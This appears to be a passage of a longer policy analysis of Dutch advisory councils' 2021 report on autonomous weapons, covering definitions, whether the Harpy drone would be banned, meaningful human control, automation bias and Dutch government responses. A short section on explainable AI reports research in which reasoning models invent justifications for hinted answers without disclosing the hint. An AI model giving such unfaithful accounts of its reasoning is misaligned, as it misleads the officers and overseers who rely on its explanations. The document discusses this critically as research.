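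Amoroso and Tamburrini had accepted level V for weapons that people confine very tightly in space and time. The councils did not repeat this exception when they introduced the scale, so their version is stricter than the original at level V. It is more lenient at level IV, which Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted only for defensive systems.

The scale also fits badly with the councils' approach to control. People take part in a level V attack by setting its goals at the planning stage. In 2015 the councils regarded planning as a main source of human control. In 2021 they still held that one should look at the whole decision-making process, and that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier control should come. By that reasoning, a level V weapon needs very careful planning, but humans can still control it.

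### Where does Harpy belong now?

Harpy was the councils' main example of an autonomous weapon in 2015. Under the description in the 2021 summary, its category depends on what "without human involvement" means. Harpy is fully autonomous if the phrase refers only to selecting and attacking the particular radar, but not if it refers to every stage, because people choose the target type and the area.

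The councils gave a second description later in the summary, where they wrote that the law rules out fully autonomous weapons that learn their own rules and select and attack targets without human involvement "or without the possibility of human intervention". They added in brackets that such weapons therefore lack meaningful human control.

The English versions describe the weapons' use of learning differently. In the summary of the full report, the weapons "self-learn rules". In the AIV and CAVV summary of 3 December 2021, as in the fifth chapter of the full report, they "apply machine learning to interpret rules". These are different abilities. A drone that decides for itself to start attacking bridges has learned a new rule, whereas a drone whose makers trained it on pictures of tanks, and whose crew told it to attack tanks, only uses machine learning to apply a rule that people gave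 it. The second kind is much easier to build, and a ban that covered it would affect far more weapons.

Harpy does neither, as far as the councils describe it, so it falls outside this description if learning is required. But the remark in brackets suggests that being unable to intervene is enough to remove meaningful human control. If so, Harpy lacks such control whether or not it learns, and nobody may use it. That reading contradicts the 2015 report, in which the councils argued at length that people can have meaningful control over a weapon they can't stop.

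The first chapter of the full report, however, names Harpy as an example of a *partially autonomous* weapon, a category the councils took from France and treated as semi-autonomous. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* rejected fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command and offer no assurance of complying with humanitarian law. But the committee did not want to reject partially autonomous weapons too. The councils credited their list of examples to an article by Jeangène Vilmer (2021), *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*.

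The French category of fully autonomous weapons is narrow. The French trade publication ActuIA reported that the Ministry of the Armed Forces condemned weapons that can change their own rules for using lethal force beyond the framework people first set. Harpy cannot do this, so it counts as only partially autonomous.

The councils wrote that a partially autonomous weapon cannot start using lethal force without human intervention. Once launched, Harpy attacks without any further human action, so it meets this condition only if launching it counts as the intervention.

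| Test in the 2021 report | Harpy's class |
|---|---|
| No human involvement in selecting and attacking the particular target | Fully autonomous |
| No human involvement at any stage | Semi-autonomous |
| The weapon learns its own rules | Semi-autonomous |
| No possibility of human intervention | Fully autonomous |
| Level V of the autonomy scale | Fully autonomous |
| The list of partially autonomous weapons | Semi-autonomous |

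The confusion probably comes from combining two sources with different aims. The French committee placed the limit where a weapon starts to change its own rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had written for a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, placed it roughly where human supervision ends. Harpy falls between the two limits because it operates without supervision but follows its programmed criteria.

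The SGR-A1 sentry gun raises the same problem as Harpy. The councils presented it as a well-known "lethal autonomous weapon system", a term they had said refers to fully autonomous weapons, but in the list of terms at the back they called it semi-autonomous. Manufacturers' own language does not help classify these weapons either. In a note to Sauer (2021), *Stepping back from the brink*, Harpy appears under its maker's slogan, "Autonomous Weapon for All Weather".

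Harpy's place in the list is the clearest evidence of the councils' intent, and it suggests that they did not mean to ban it. But the full text leaves the question partly open, because diplomats writing a treaty would start from the definitions and the scale, and a government that wanted to ban Harpy could quote both.

### The proposed ban

AIV and CAVV argued that using fully autonomous weapons is already unlawful, because humanitarian law requires someone to apply distinction, proportionality and precaution. The weapons can't do this, and no person does it for them. The councils advised the government to work for a treaty that makes the prohibition explicit, preferably a new protocol to the CCW, although they also mentioned a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The treaty would prohibit both developing and using these weapons, and could also regulate semi-autonomous weapons.

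This argument supports the narrow reading of "fully autonomous". Before a commander launches a Harpy, he can consider which radars are in the area and whether civilians are near them. He may do this badly, but a person is still applying the law. The argument applies only to weapons for which nobody has made this assessment at any stage.

It also supports a ban on use better than a ban on development. A rule against unlawful attacks does not clearly prevent a laboratory from building a prototype and testing it on an empty range. The councils presented the protocol as mostly making existing rules explicit, but a ban on development would be a new rule.

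An explicit ban would also last longer than the implicit one. The councils wrote that fully autonomous weapons are "not (yet)" able to apply distinction and proportionality, though they doubted that algorithms would ever be able to do so. If a weapon could one day apply them, the implicit ban would lose its main premise, while a protocol would stay in force until states changed it.

The ban would still be narrower than the one the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed in May 2021. The ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it also opposed any use of autonomous weapons against people. The councils disagreed with the second point. They thought that in some situations the risk to civilians would be minimal, and that a semi-autonomous weapon under meaningful human control could then lawfully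 attack enemy fighters.

In July 2015, more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", a proposal the councils reported that year. In 2021 the councils moved close to this proposal by calling for a ban with almost the same limit, but they did not confine it to offensive weapons.

### Does it help to ban weapons that nobody plans to build?

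One objection is that the ban would change very little. On the narrow reading, it covers weapons that the councils had thought no state would want. Governments could sign it without giving up any weapons or changing any plans, and then claim to have dealt with the problem. PAX had made a similar complaint about the first report.

Banning a weapon early can be worthwhile, though. States agreed to the protocol on blinding lasers before those weapons were widely used, and it is easier to give up a weapon before armies depend on it. But blinding lasers were a realistic prospect, while a defence ministry is unlikely to order a weapon that formulates its own military objectives.

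The better reply is that states may lose control without planning to, as the councils warned in 2015. An explicit rule would give engineers, weapon reviewers and commanders a reason to stop before that happens.

Whether the rule would work depends on where it sets the limit. Suppose an army buys a drone and updates its software every year. At first, an operator has to approve each target. After the first update, he can only veto targets the drone selects, and after the second, he has five seconds to do so. The third update allows the drone to keep attacking when it has lost contact. After the fourth, it uses data from earlier flights to adjust how it recognizes military vehicles.

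A ban on weapons without any human involvement would not stop any of these updates, because a commander still decides to launch the drone. A ban on weapons that make their own rules might stop the last one, but the army's lawyers could argue that the drone was only getting better at applying its existing rule. The autonomy scale would do more, because once the drone can attack without contact, it reaches level V when contact fails, and a reviewer can check for this without deciding how much control is left.

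A ban based on the scale would protect better against a gradual loss of control, but it would also prohibit Harpy. Countries that own such weapons would have a strong reason to block the protocol, and they could do so because the CCW works by consensus. The narrow ban is easier to agree on because it prohibits so little. One compromise would be to ban level V weapons in general but allow them within strict limits on area, time and type of target, as Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested for a few cases.

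In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer argues for a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than focusing on a class of forbidden weapons. He admits that such a duty is hard to negotiate, because it needs new diplomatic language and because armed forces value autonomy, but he thinks the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. The duty would apply to all five versions of the invented drone. However, nobody can say exactly where meaningful control ends, as the Dutch ministers had conceded in 2016.

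### The forecasts after ten years

The councils limited most of their first report to a period that ended in October 2025. If they were right in 2021 about the Israeli drones in Gaza, their forecast about swarms came true early.

The councils were wrong about artificial intelligence in general. By 2026, AI models could interpret text and pictures together, reason about unfamiliar situations and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A weapon may still be unable to judge proportionality, because the most capable models run in large data centres, while a small drone is limited to the computer it carries and faces an enemy who is trying to deceive it. But the councils can no longer assume that computers' poor reasoning about context will always limit what weapons can do.

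The forecast about fully autonomous weapons, under the strictest 2015 definition, has probably held. A weapon that chose its own military objectives and decided when to deploy itself would be useless to most governments, for the reason the councils gave.

Other weapons, such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, use machine learning to find targets. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2 against retreating troops in 2020. The panel said such weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, but it did not show that a Kargu-2 had selected and attacked a person by itself. In December 2021, the councils listed the drone as partially autonomous and did not discuss this episode.

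In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, uses artificial intelligence to search for and select targets by itself. The service was describing an enemy's weapon, and its account covers what the drone can do more than how Russian crews use it. If the account is accurate and nobody can call the drone back, the V2U is an autonomous weapon in the 2015 sense and would be at level V of the 2021 scale. It would not be fully autonomous in the strict 2015 sense, because people choose when and where to launch it.

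A weapon like this is a harder case than Harpy, which looks for a particular radar signal, so its users can know fairly precisely what will trigger an attack. A drone that recognises vehicles from pictures may respond to features that nobody chose, and it operates over land, where civilians also drive vehicles. The councils had expected autonomous weapons to be of limited use in wars fought among civilians, but an army willing to accept more mistakes may still find them useful.

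The councils argued against a moratorium partly by forecasting that autonomous weapons would stay under meaningful human control. That forecast is much harder to check. Someone still decides to launch each drone, so in that minimal sense people remain in the wider loop. But the councils also required the commander to know enough about the weapon and the area. An investigator could establish this only from the commander's orders, the test results and the weapon's recorded data. Armies at war rarely publish any of these, so outsiders could hardly ever prove the forecast wrong.

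## Human control from design to use in the 2021 report

A ban on fully autonomous weapons would still let states build semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control. AIV and CAVV wanted this control to be meaningful, but they admitted that this requirement alone was too vague for anyone to tell in practice whether a weapon met it. In 2021 they therefore tried to specify who must exercise control, at what stage and with what knowledge. They described these proposals as a key difference from their first report.

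### Who must do what at each stage

In 2015 the councils treated good design and testing as conditions for control over the later use of a weapon. In 2021 they treated design and testing as stages at which people already exercise control. They used a model from the Asser Institute with three stages: development, procurement and deployment.

Suppose a company is building a drone that recognises mobile rocket launchers in camera images. The drone proposes a target, and an operator on the ground decides whether to attack it.

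The developers act first, by deciding which assessments the software makes and what the operator sees. Boutin wants them to treat the law as a design requirement from the start, which she calls "compliance by design". For example, they might program the drone's software not to propose any target close to a hospital on the no-strike list. The councils had suggested fail-safes in 2015, and in 2021 they also wanted weapons to switch themselves off if they operate for longer or over a larger area than planned.

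The state that buys the drone must then test and certify it, and its lawyers must carry out the article 36 review. In their ninth recommendation, the councils said the buyer should also assess how well the developer has designed the operator's side of the system, and should put requirements for this in the contract. This is one of their more practical proposals, because a buyer has the most influence before it pays.

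Next, politicians decide whether to allow the drone in a particular conflict. They might restrict it to the open sea or to areas outside cities, allow it only for defence, or forbid its use against people. The Dutch government informs parliament about military missions in an "article 100 letter", named after an article of the constitution. The councils wanted the government to give autonomous weapons more attention in these letters. But the letters do not cover the collective defence of NATO territory, which is probably where Dutch forces would need such weapons most.

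At the deployment stage, the commander decides where and when to use the drone, and can have someone keep monitoring its performance. The operator handles the drone and can override it. Boutin wants to move important human decisions to the earlier stages, partly because she doubts how much operators really control.

The councils asked that everyone who decides on the use of a weapon have at least a basic understanding of the information and the context. The drone's operator would need to know how often the software mistakes other vehicles for launchers, and whether civilians use the road below. The purpose, an informed decision about whether an attack is lawful, is the same as that of the "sufficient information" of 2015, though "basic" sounds less demanding. The councils also asked whether an operator must approve each target or need only be able to block one, but they did not answer the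 question.

The councils also wrote that control should never rest with a single person. Sharing control gives several people a chance to notice a mistake, but each may assume that someone else has checked whether the software confuses launchers with fire engines. The councils saw this danger and warned against excessive "fragmentation". They could have added Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that at least one person understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

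### A change of mind about intervention

AIV and CAVV also listed possible criteria for regulating semi-autonomous weapons: the type of target, the duration, the area, the circumstances, and the conditions for people and machines to work together well. The first four mostly repeat the factors they named in 2015, but in more definite terms. For instance, far-reaching autonomy may be acceptable against incoming missiles but is harder to justify against people.

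Under one of the criteria, the councils would accept more autonomy where the opponent is absent and so can't disrupt the weapon or its communications. This is odd, because armies seldom send weapons to places without an enemy.

Under the last criterion, operators should be able to monitor a weapon and its surroundings remotely so that they can intervene, especially if it may use lethal force. This is a major change from 2015, when AIV and CAVV answered a similar demand from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the example of the catapult. The councils did not explain why they had moved closer to the committee's position, and they presented remote monitoring only as a possible criterion. If states made it a rule, Harpy would break it, although the councils had listed Harpy as semi-autonomous.

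Much of the rest spells out what the councils wrote in 2015 about design, testing and training. The proposals about contracts and letters to parliament go further because they assign tasks to particular officials.

### Automation bias and what the operator sees

*Human-machine interaction* is the way people and machines exchange information and divide the work. If the drone operator's screen shows only a position and the words "launcher, 94%", the operator has little reason to disagree. The operator can judge better if the screen also shows the camera image, the nearby buildings and the other vehicles that the software considered.

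But the operator may still approve whatever the drone proposes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. An operator who has seen the drone identify 200 launchers correctly may only glance at the next target, which is actually a fire engine with its ladder raised. Boutin writes that human control then becomes superficial, even if it formally looks meaningful. The councils suggested building a technological "mediation tool" into the system to prevent this, but said little about how it would work.

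Michael Horowitz, whose account of human control the councils adopted in 2015, has since helped measure the bias among future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) describes an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

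The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the trials, compared with 9% for 702 university-educated young people from nine countries. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the rate was about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the others.

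This gives some support to the councils' advice to train soldiers to work with such systems. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a good reason to give operators accurate test results. But the experiment does not show that training caused the difference between the groups, and a survey is much less stressful than combat. Even at the cadets' rate, an operator would accept about one in twelve of the system's mistakes.

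People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. The cadets failed to switch to correct advice from the AI in about 44% of the trials, roughly the same rate as the comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that some cadets may have been confident in their first answer, so this figure probably overstates distrust of AI.

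Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator may therefore be less careful with a better drone and catch a smaller share of its mistakes, though the drone could still make fewer mistakes overall.

### Handing decisions to the machine

Under *transfer of control*, people hand decisions to a machine only in circumstances they have defined beforehand. A frigate's crew might approve every shot until the radar detects four missiles less than twenty seconds away. The ship's gun would then fire by itself until the missiles were gone.

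This avoids relying on an operator who is too slow, but the system has to detect when the conditions apply. If it misidentifies friendly aircraft as missiles, it takes over when the crew should be deciding.

The councils also wanted designers to consider *machine ethics*, meaning that people program in advance which decisions a system can make. Designers could add a mechanism that intervenes when the system approaches a legal or ethical limit. The councils accepted that unforeseen events would still happen in complex operations, however well people prepared and tested the system.

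### What "explainable at all times" would require

In their eighth recommendation, the councils advised the government to base its policy on *explainable artificial intelligence*. They cited IBM's definition, which covers methods that let people understand and trust the results of machine learning. The technology in semi-autonomous weapons, including its mathematical models and data, would have to be "explainable at all times".

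In 2015 the councils already required that people be able to anticipate a weapon's behaviour and explain it afterwards. The 2021 requirement is much stricter if "at all times" includes the moment when an operator must decide.

Harpy could probably meet this requirement because it responds to a known radar signal. The camera drone is harder to explain because its software learned from pictures and may contain millions of numerical weights. Engineers can describe how the software was trained, but the operator wants to know why the drone marked a particular lorry.

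Many explanation methods use a separate program to find out what influenced a model's result, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes. For the drone, this program might highlight a tube on the back of the lorry. But *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that such explanations only approximate a system's outputs and do not describe how it reasons. The drone might have responded to mud under the lorry, much as the program that told wolves from huskies responded to snow.

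*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes "post-hoc rationalisation" from "introspective" explanations, which are based on the actual decision process. One of its examples is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Most current methods provide post-hoc explanations, which merely fit the output and may be of little use to someone who has to correct the fault or establish who is accountable.

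Speed is also a problem. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) is about teaching software, but the problems it describes apply to other AI systems too. Popular methods for explaining predictions can need too much computing for real-time use, and different methods often explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. An operator with ten seconds to decide has no time to work out which explanation is right.

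There may be a more basic obstacle to explaining every decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) informally conjectures that a model must already be simple if it allows useful local post-hoc explanations for every input. If this is correct, a ministry that relied on such methods would have to give up complex image recognition or accept that some explanations will be useless.

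The councils wanted a system that recommends a solution to "coherently demonstrate" its reasons, but a coherent explanation can still be false. Some newer AI models write out their reasoning in words, and staff might use one to help choose targets. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a research survey, describes experiments in which researchers added a hint about the answer to a question. The models often invented a derivation for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In a headquarters, a model might recommend a building as a target because an officer's note called it suspicious, then justify the choice with a page about vehicle movements.

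This could make automation bias worse, since written reasoning can persuade people even when it does not reflect how the model reached its decision, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, though faithfulness also depends on the task. According to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), explanations help somewhat to predict a model's behaviour, but it is still hard to predict when they will be unfaithful. This last problem is the most serious for a commander, who needs to know when to rely on an explanation.

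The recommendation is more realistic if it applies to the system as a whole. The ministry could require records of the training data, error rates for different kinds of terrain, and a log of every attack. The councils partly supported this reading when they wrote that explainable AI can describe a model's structure, expected effects and possible biases. This information would help a commander decide where to use the drone, even if nobody could explain why it marked a particular lorry.

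### Why the councils also wanted investment

AIV and CAVV called their advice a two-track approach. They wanted the government to regulate semi-autonomous weapons and also to spend more on developing and buying them. They reasoned that because other countries were acquiring these weapons quickly, the Netherlands needed both rules and armed forces that could defend it.

The councils' clearest military reason was speed. People react too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile, but an automatic air-defence system can respond in a split second. Machines can also do what the councils called "dull, dirty and dangerous" work, such as clearing mines or taking supplies to the front. The councils wanted investment in offensive uses as well. Speed is a convincing reason for automating missile defence, but it does not show that the Netherlands needs drones that search for people or vehicles.

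The EU's members had a financial reason to cooperate, because together they had the world's second-largest defence budget, at €234 billion, but mostly developed such weapons separately. They also disagreed about what to do. France wanted to develop more military technology, Germany gave priority to regulation, and Austria opposed semi-autonomous lethal weapons. The councils' sixth recommendation was to develop and produce semi-autonomous weapons jointly with EU partners, the United States, the United Kingdom and other NATO allies. The councils said these countries should also control exports and screen foreign investments, so that China and Russia could not use European technology to improve their own weapons.

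The seventh recommendation was about common standards within NATO. Forces from different countries can fight together more effectively if their systems can exchange data. NATO had published its first artificial intelligence strategy in October 2021, including principles for responsible use, but it cannot pass laws and depends on its members to apply those principles.

In their third recommendation, the councils called on the government to take a more active part in writing international rules for developing, buying and using these weapons. In 2019, the states in the CCW had agreed on eleven guiding principles, but the councils considered these too general. They wanted the government to prepare the Dutch position in regular talks with companies, researchers and civil society organisations.

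### Do the two tracks conflict?

The councils supported investment "provided" that states regulated the weapons better, but they did not say whether the Netherlands should wait for new rules before buying any. If the country waits for a treaty, Dutch forces may go without the weapons for many years. If it buys them before then, the condition means little unless the government applies strict rules of its own.

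Suppose an ally offers a drone that attacks the target it has chosen unless the operator vetoes the attack within five seconds. The drone works well with other NATO systems, but its software is secret. Dutch reviewers want the operator to approve each target and want to know how the developer tested the software. The Netherlands needs only forty drones, so the manufacturer may refuse to change the design. If it refuses, the ministry must lower its standard or do without the drone.

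Joint development is the councils' best answer to this problem, because a country that helps design a weapon can ask for an approval step before the software is finished. In their reply to the councils, the foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), added that commercial AI applications must meet the Dutch defence organisation's own guidelines, and that the Netherlands should avoid depending completely on another power, even an ally, for certain technologies. The European Defence Fund also does not finance lethal autonomous weapons that leave no room for meaningful human control over attacks on people.

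These safeguards cover what the Netherlands buys and what the fund pays for, but not information from an ally's systems. A Dutch frigate's crew could follow strict rules and still receive a target that an ally's software had labelled hostile, and Dutch reviewers might never have examined that software. Common data standards make this exchange easier. To protect human control, they would also need to require that each label include the software's confidence level and whether a person had checked it.

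The conflict is harder to avoid when militaries buy a weapon for its speed, because requiring people to approve each shot removes that advantage. The councils allowed far-reaching autonomy for missile defence, but attack drones can also depend on speed. A drone that waits for approval may lose to one that does not, so each side has a reason to give its operators less time. International rules could limit this pressure, but the councils observed that states had become less willing to accept such rules.

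## The government's answer of 2022 and Dutch policy since

Seven months before AIV and CAVV called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a member of parliament had already proposed one. Salima Belhaj of D66 did so in an initiative memorandum, in which a member proposes a policy to the government rather than a law. She made six requests:

1. a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and bans fully autonomous weapons;
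2. pressure on other states to write article 36 reviews into their national law;
3. an explicit list of the steps in targeting that a person must carry out;
4. no Dutch, EU or NATO money for developing fully autonomous weapons;
5. a data recorder in every autonomous weapon that the Netherlands develops or buys;
6. attention to autonomous weapons in the article 100 letters about military missions.

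### What the cabinet told parliament in 2021

The defence and foreign ministers, Bijleveld-Schouten and Kaag, replied on 28 June in the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021). They wrote that their position rested largely on the councils' 2015 advice and that they would review that position once the update arrived. Meanwhile, they repeated that people must always be in the wider loop. They described fully autonomous weapons simply as weapons not under meaningful human control.

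The ministers granted little of Belhaj's main request. They thought that existing international law already set the standard and that states first had to agree on the basic terms. They sorted the states in the CCW talks into three groups. About thirty, including Austria and Pakistan, wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, and a few, such as Russia, wanted no further measures. The Netherlands belonged to a large middle group with the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden. These states considered existing law sufficient for the time being but wanted more guidance on interpreting it.

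Like their predecessors in 2016, the ministers said that people must program the features of the targets, decide to use the weapon and assess the result. They also referred to an autonomous weapon "zoals hierboven gedefinieerd" (as defined above), but nothing earlier in their letter defines one, so readers had to look for the definition in older documents.

The ministers replied that every system the Netherlands acquires can already record data, though the systems differ in what they record. They also wrote that every weapon available to Dutch forces on a mission has passed an article 36 review. This does not address Belhaj's point about article 100 letters. She wanted parliament to discuss the risks of using a weapon in a particular mission, but lawyers carry out the article 36 review before anyone knows where the forces will use the weapon.

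Members of parliament debated the memorandum on 13 December 2021, ten days after the councils published their second report. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021), the Christian Democrat Boswijk complained about the timing. The cabinet had asked for the advice to arrive well before the CCW's review conference, but it came at the last moment, so parliament had no government response to discuss.

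The members did not all mean the same thing by "fully autonomous". Belhaj explained that her memorandum defined "autonomous" as partially autonomous. Van Wijngaarden of the VVD argued that a fully autonomous weapon might be the only defence against a missile flying at nine times the speed of sound. Such a defence would be semi-autonomous in the councils' 2021 sense as long as its operators could switch it off, and the councils wanted to allow it. He and the councils may therefore have disagreed only about what to call the weapon.

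Van Wijngaarden also opposed a new treaty. He thought existing law was enough and wanted the Netherlands to stay close to its NATO allies instead of siding with Pakistan and Zimbabwe. Two years earlier, Sven Koopmans of the same party had asked for a binding international instrument. Dassen of the small party Volt supported a treaty but warned that if states defined its central term, meaningful human control, differently, some would use the differences to keep their own technology outside the rules.

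### The ten recommendations

A new cabinet answered the councils on 17 June 2022. Hoekstra and Ollongren went through the recommendations one by one. They used the term "partially autonomous" for the weapons the councils had also called "semi-autonomous".

| The councils' recommendation, in short | The ministers' answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay more attention to developments | Accepted |
| 2. Pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Accepted in full, with conditions on its wording |
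| 3. Help more actively to write rules for partially autonomous weapons | Accepted |
| 4. Call on states to carry out weapon reviews or write them into law | Accepted in part |
| 5. Keep meaningful human control as the basis for those rules | Accepted, but without a definition |
| 6. Develop weapons with allies, control exports and screen investments | Largely accepted |
| 7. Promote common standards in NATO | Accepted in substance |
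| 8. Base policy on explainable artificial intelligence | Accepted |
| 9. Make agreements with companies and researchers | Accepted |
| 10. Update the advice | Accepted, without a date |

The conditions on the ban matter more than the words "in full". The ministers wanted a definition narrow enough to leave out Goalkeeper and Patriot, but not so narrow that the ban would have no practical effect. They also wanted every state that actively develops autonomous weapons to join, so any of those states could make the ban less worthwhile to the Netherlands by staying out.

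The ministers also wanted the Dutch forces to be free to work with allies on research into fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. The councils had proposed banning the development of such weapons as well as their use. Studying a captured drone is clearly different from developing one, but engineers may have to build a copy of a weapon to test a defence against it. The ministers did not explain where research would end and development begin.

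The fourth recommendation is the only one the ministers partly declined. They refused to press for mandatory full disclosure of weapon reviews, because it could harm state security or reveal commercial secrets. They also thought each state should decide for itself whether to put its review procedure into law, since extra demands might discourage states from setting one up. Both reasons are sensible, but the ministers did not consider a duty to publish only the conditions attached to an approval.

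At home, they promised to explore a legal basis for the Dutch review committee. They rejected the idea that it should also coordinate talks with companies and scientists, because its main job is to give a legal judgment and coordinating such talks is a matter of policy.

The ministers accepted the councils' strictest wording on explainable AI and added to it. In the Dutch text, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the models and data behind these weapons must be traceable and explainable at all times. The Ministry of Defence was already developing standards for documenting how an algorithm works and what choices its developers made, and wanted auditors to be able to check algorithms against them. These measures would help an investigator more than an operator who has only seconds to decide.

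The councils had also suggested making states liable even without fault. The ministers promised only to explore forms of state responsibility, and helped to pay for a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They did not respond to the councils' proposal, which Belhaj had also made, to give autonomous weapons more attention in article 100 letters.

### Four groups of states and a corrected term

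By 2022 the ministers distinguished four groups of states instead of three. The first group thinks existing law is adequate and wants nothing more. The second wants to clarify the law but is not, or not yet, willing to support a ban or new duties. The third wants some prohibitions, for example on fully autonomous weapons, and duties for the weapons that remain legal. The fourth wants to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and set far-reaching duties for the rest.

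Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the Netherlands had belonged to the second group "for a long time", but they did not say which group it had joined. It was evidently the third, because they had just accepted a ban on fully autonomous weapons and further rules for the others. In June 2021, the government had defended the middle position, but now it would work for an explicit prohibition.

In a footnote, the ministers also corrected the councils' statement that "lethal autonomous weapon system" refers to a fully autonomous weapon. They replied that the term does not necessarily mean that in the international talks. The term is in the official name of the expert group in Geneva, so if the councils were right, the group could discuss only weapons that the Netherlands wants to ban. On the ministers' reading, the group can also write rules for weapons that would stay legal, and most of the practical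 questions are about those weapons.

### A ban without a definition

The ministers accepted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They reported the councils' distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons but did not define either class themselves. They said the ban was meant to preserve human judgment when people deploy a weapon. It is still unclear, as it was in the councils' report, whether that purpose requires a ban on Harpy.

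In its 2022 letter, the government neither repeated nor withdrew the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the cabinet had adopted in 2016. It observed that states had no agreed definition and called the letter the new starting point for Dutch policy. The 2015 definition thus no longer served that purpose.

The ministers also did not endorse a specific definition of meaningful human control "at the present time". They wrote that the required degree of control depends on the situation, so shooting down a missile over the open sea needs different limits from a chaotic fight in a crowded city. This reason isn't entirely convincing, because the councils' three components of 2015 already allowed for such differences. What counts as enough information is different at sea and in a city.

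### From control to judgment

The ministers agreed with the councils that, in practice, meaningful human control is about the role of human judgment in deploying a weapon. They added that control is needed to retain that judgment.

In 2015, by contrast, the councils had treated judgment as only one part of control. A government that asks only for judgment may therefore accept weapons that the councils would have rejected in 2015, though the Dutch ministers still asked for both judgment and control.

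The phrase "meaningful human control" soon disappeared from several of the main Dutch statements abroad. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva* (2023), the disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, spoke of "human judgement and control". He also asked states to look beyond "the labels of terminology" and find out where they agreed. The wish for agreement is probably the main reason for the change, since the ministers had already noted in 2022 that "meaningful human control" had no consensus behind it and that others preferred "sufficient" or "appropriate" control, or "human judgment".

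However, Dassen's warning applies here. The councils had spent a chapter explaining the vague term "meaningful", but "human judgement and control" has no such explanation, so states can more easily agree on the phrase while meaning different things by it.

### The joint proposal of 2022

The Netherlands first worked out its new position with allies. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) submitted a joint working paper to the expert group. Under their plan, states would outlaw some weapons and regulate the others. Reaching Critical Will describes this as a two-track approach, which most participating states supported in some form.

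On the first track, the seven wanted to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This is close to the French position and would cover hardly any weapon that an army deliberately sends out. For example, it would not cover a Harpy launched by a commander who answers to a superior, because the weapon would not be *completely* outside human control. Ireland objected, as Reaching Critical Will reports, that bans on weapons "beyond the pale" are a useful start but that the group should not imply they are sufficient.

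In their letter to parliament, the Dutch ministers had warned against a ban so narrow that it has no practical effect. The joint text seems to run that risk. The seven could answer that most of the restrictions would come from the second track, which is reasonable as long as states adopt binding rules for the weapons it covers.

In den Bosch went further in May 2023, telling the expert group that the Netherlands supported "a legally binding document". The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the Netherlands among the 27 sponsors of a 2023 draft General Assembly resolution on the subject.

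### The new Dutch characterisation of 2024

The government gave a new description of an autonomous weapon when the UN Secretary-General collected states' views. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems*, dated 26 April 2024, describes such a weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and apply force against a target without further human intervention".

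The government calls this a "general characterisation" rather than a definition, because it is meant to mark out the subject without prejudging which weapons are lawful. It is close to the Red Cross definition of 2016 and much broader than the Dutch definition of 2015. Three of the old conditions are gone or nearly gone:

- The targets no longer have to match predefined criteria.
- The human decision to deploy the weapon has shrunk to the words "after being activated".
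- It no longer matters whether people can stop the attack.

The third change has the largest effect. The 2015 definition excluded Goalkeeper and Patriot because their operators can intervene, but both fit the new description. In May 2016 the ministers told parliament that the Netherlands had no weapon that met the definition. Under the 2024 wording, it has at least two.

The new definition resolves several puzzles about the old one. A Harpy-type drone with an abort link now counts as an autonomous weapon, whether or not the enemy jams the link. The SGR-A1 sentry gun stays in the same class when a soldier changes its setting, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do. The definition also covers the drone that learns in flight, which fell between the 2015 classes.

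Under a second sentence of the definition, a weapon that needs "merely nominal" human input after activation still counts as autonomous. This covers the councils' example of an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up. The 2015 definition would not have covered that operator's weapon. Now a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by adding a button that the operator has no reason not to press.

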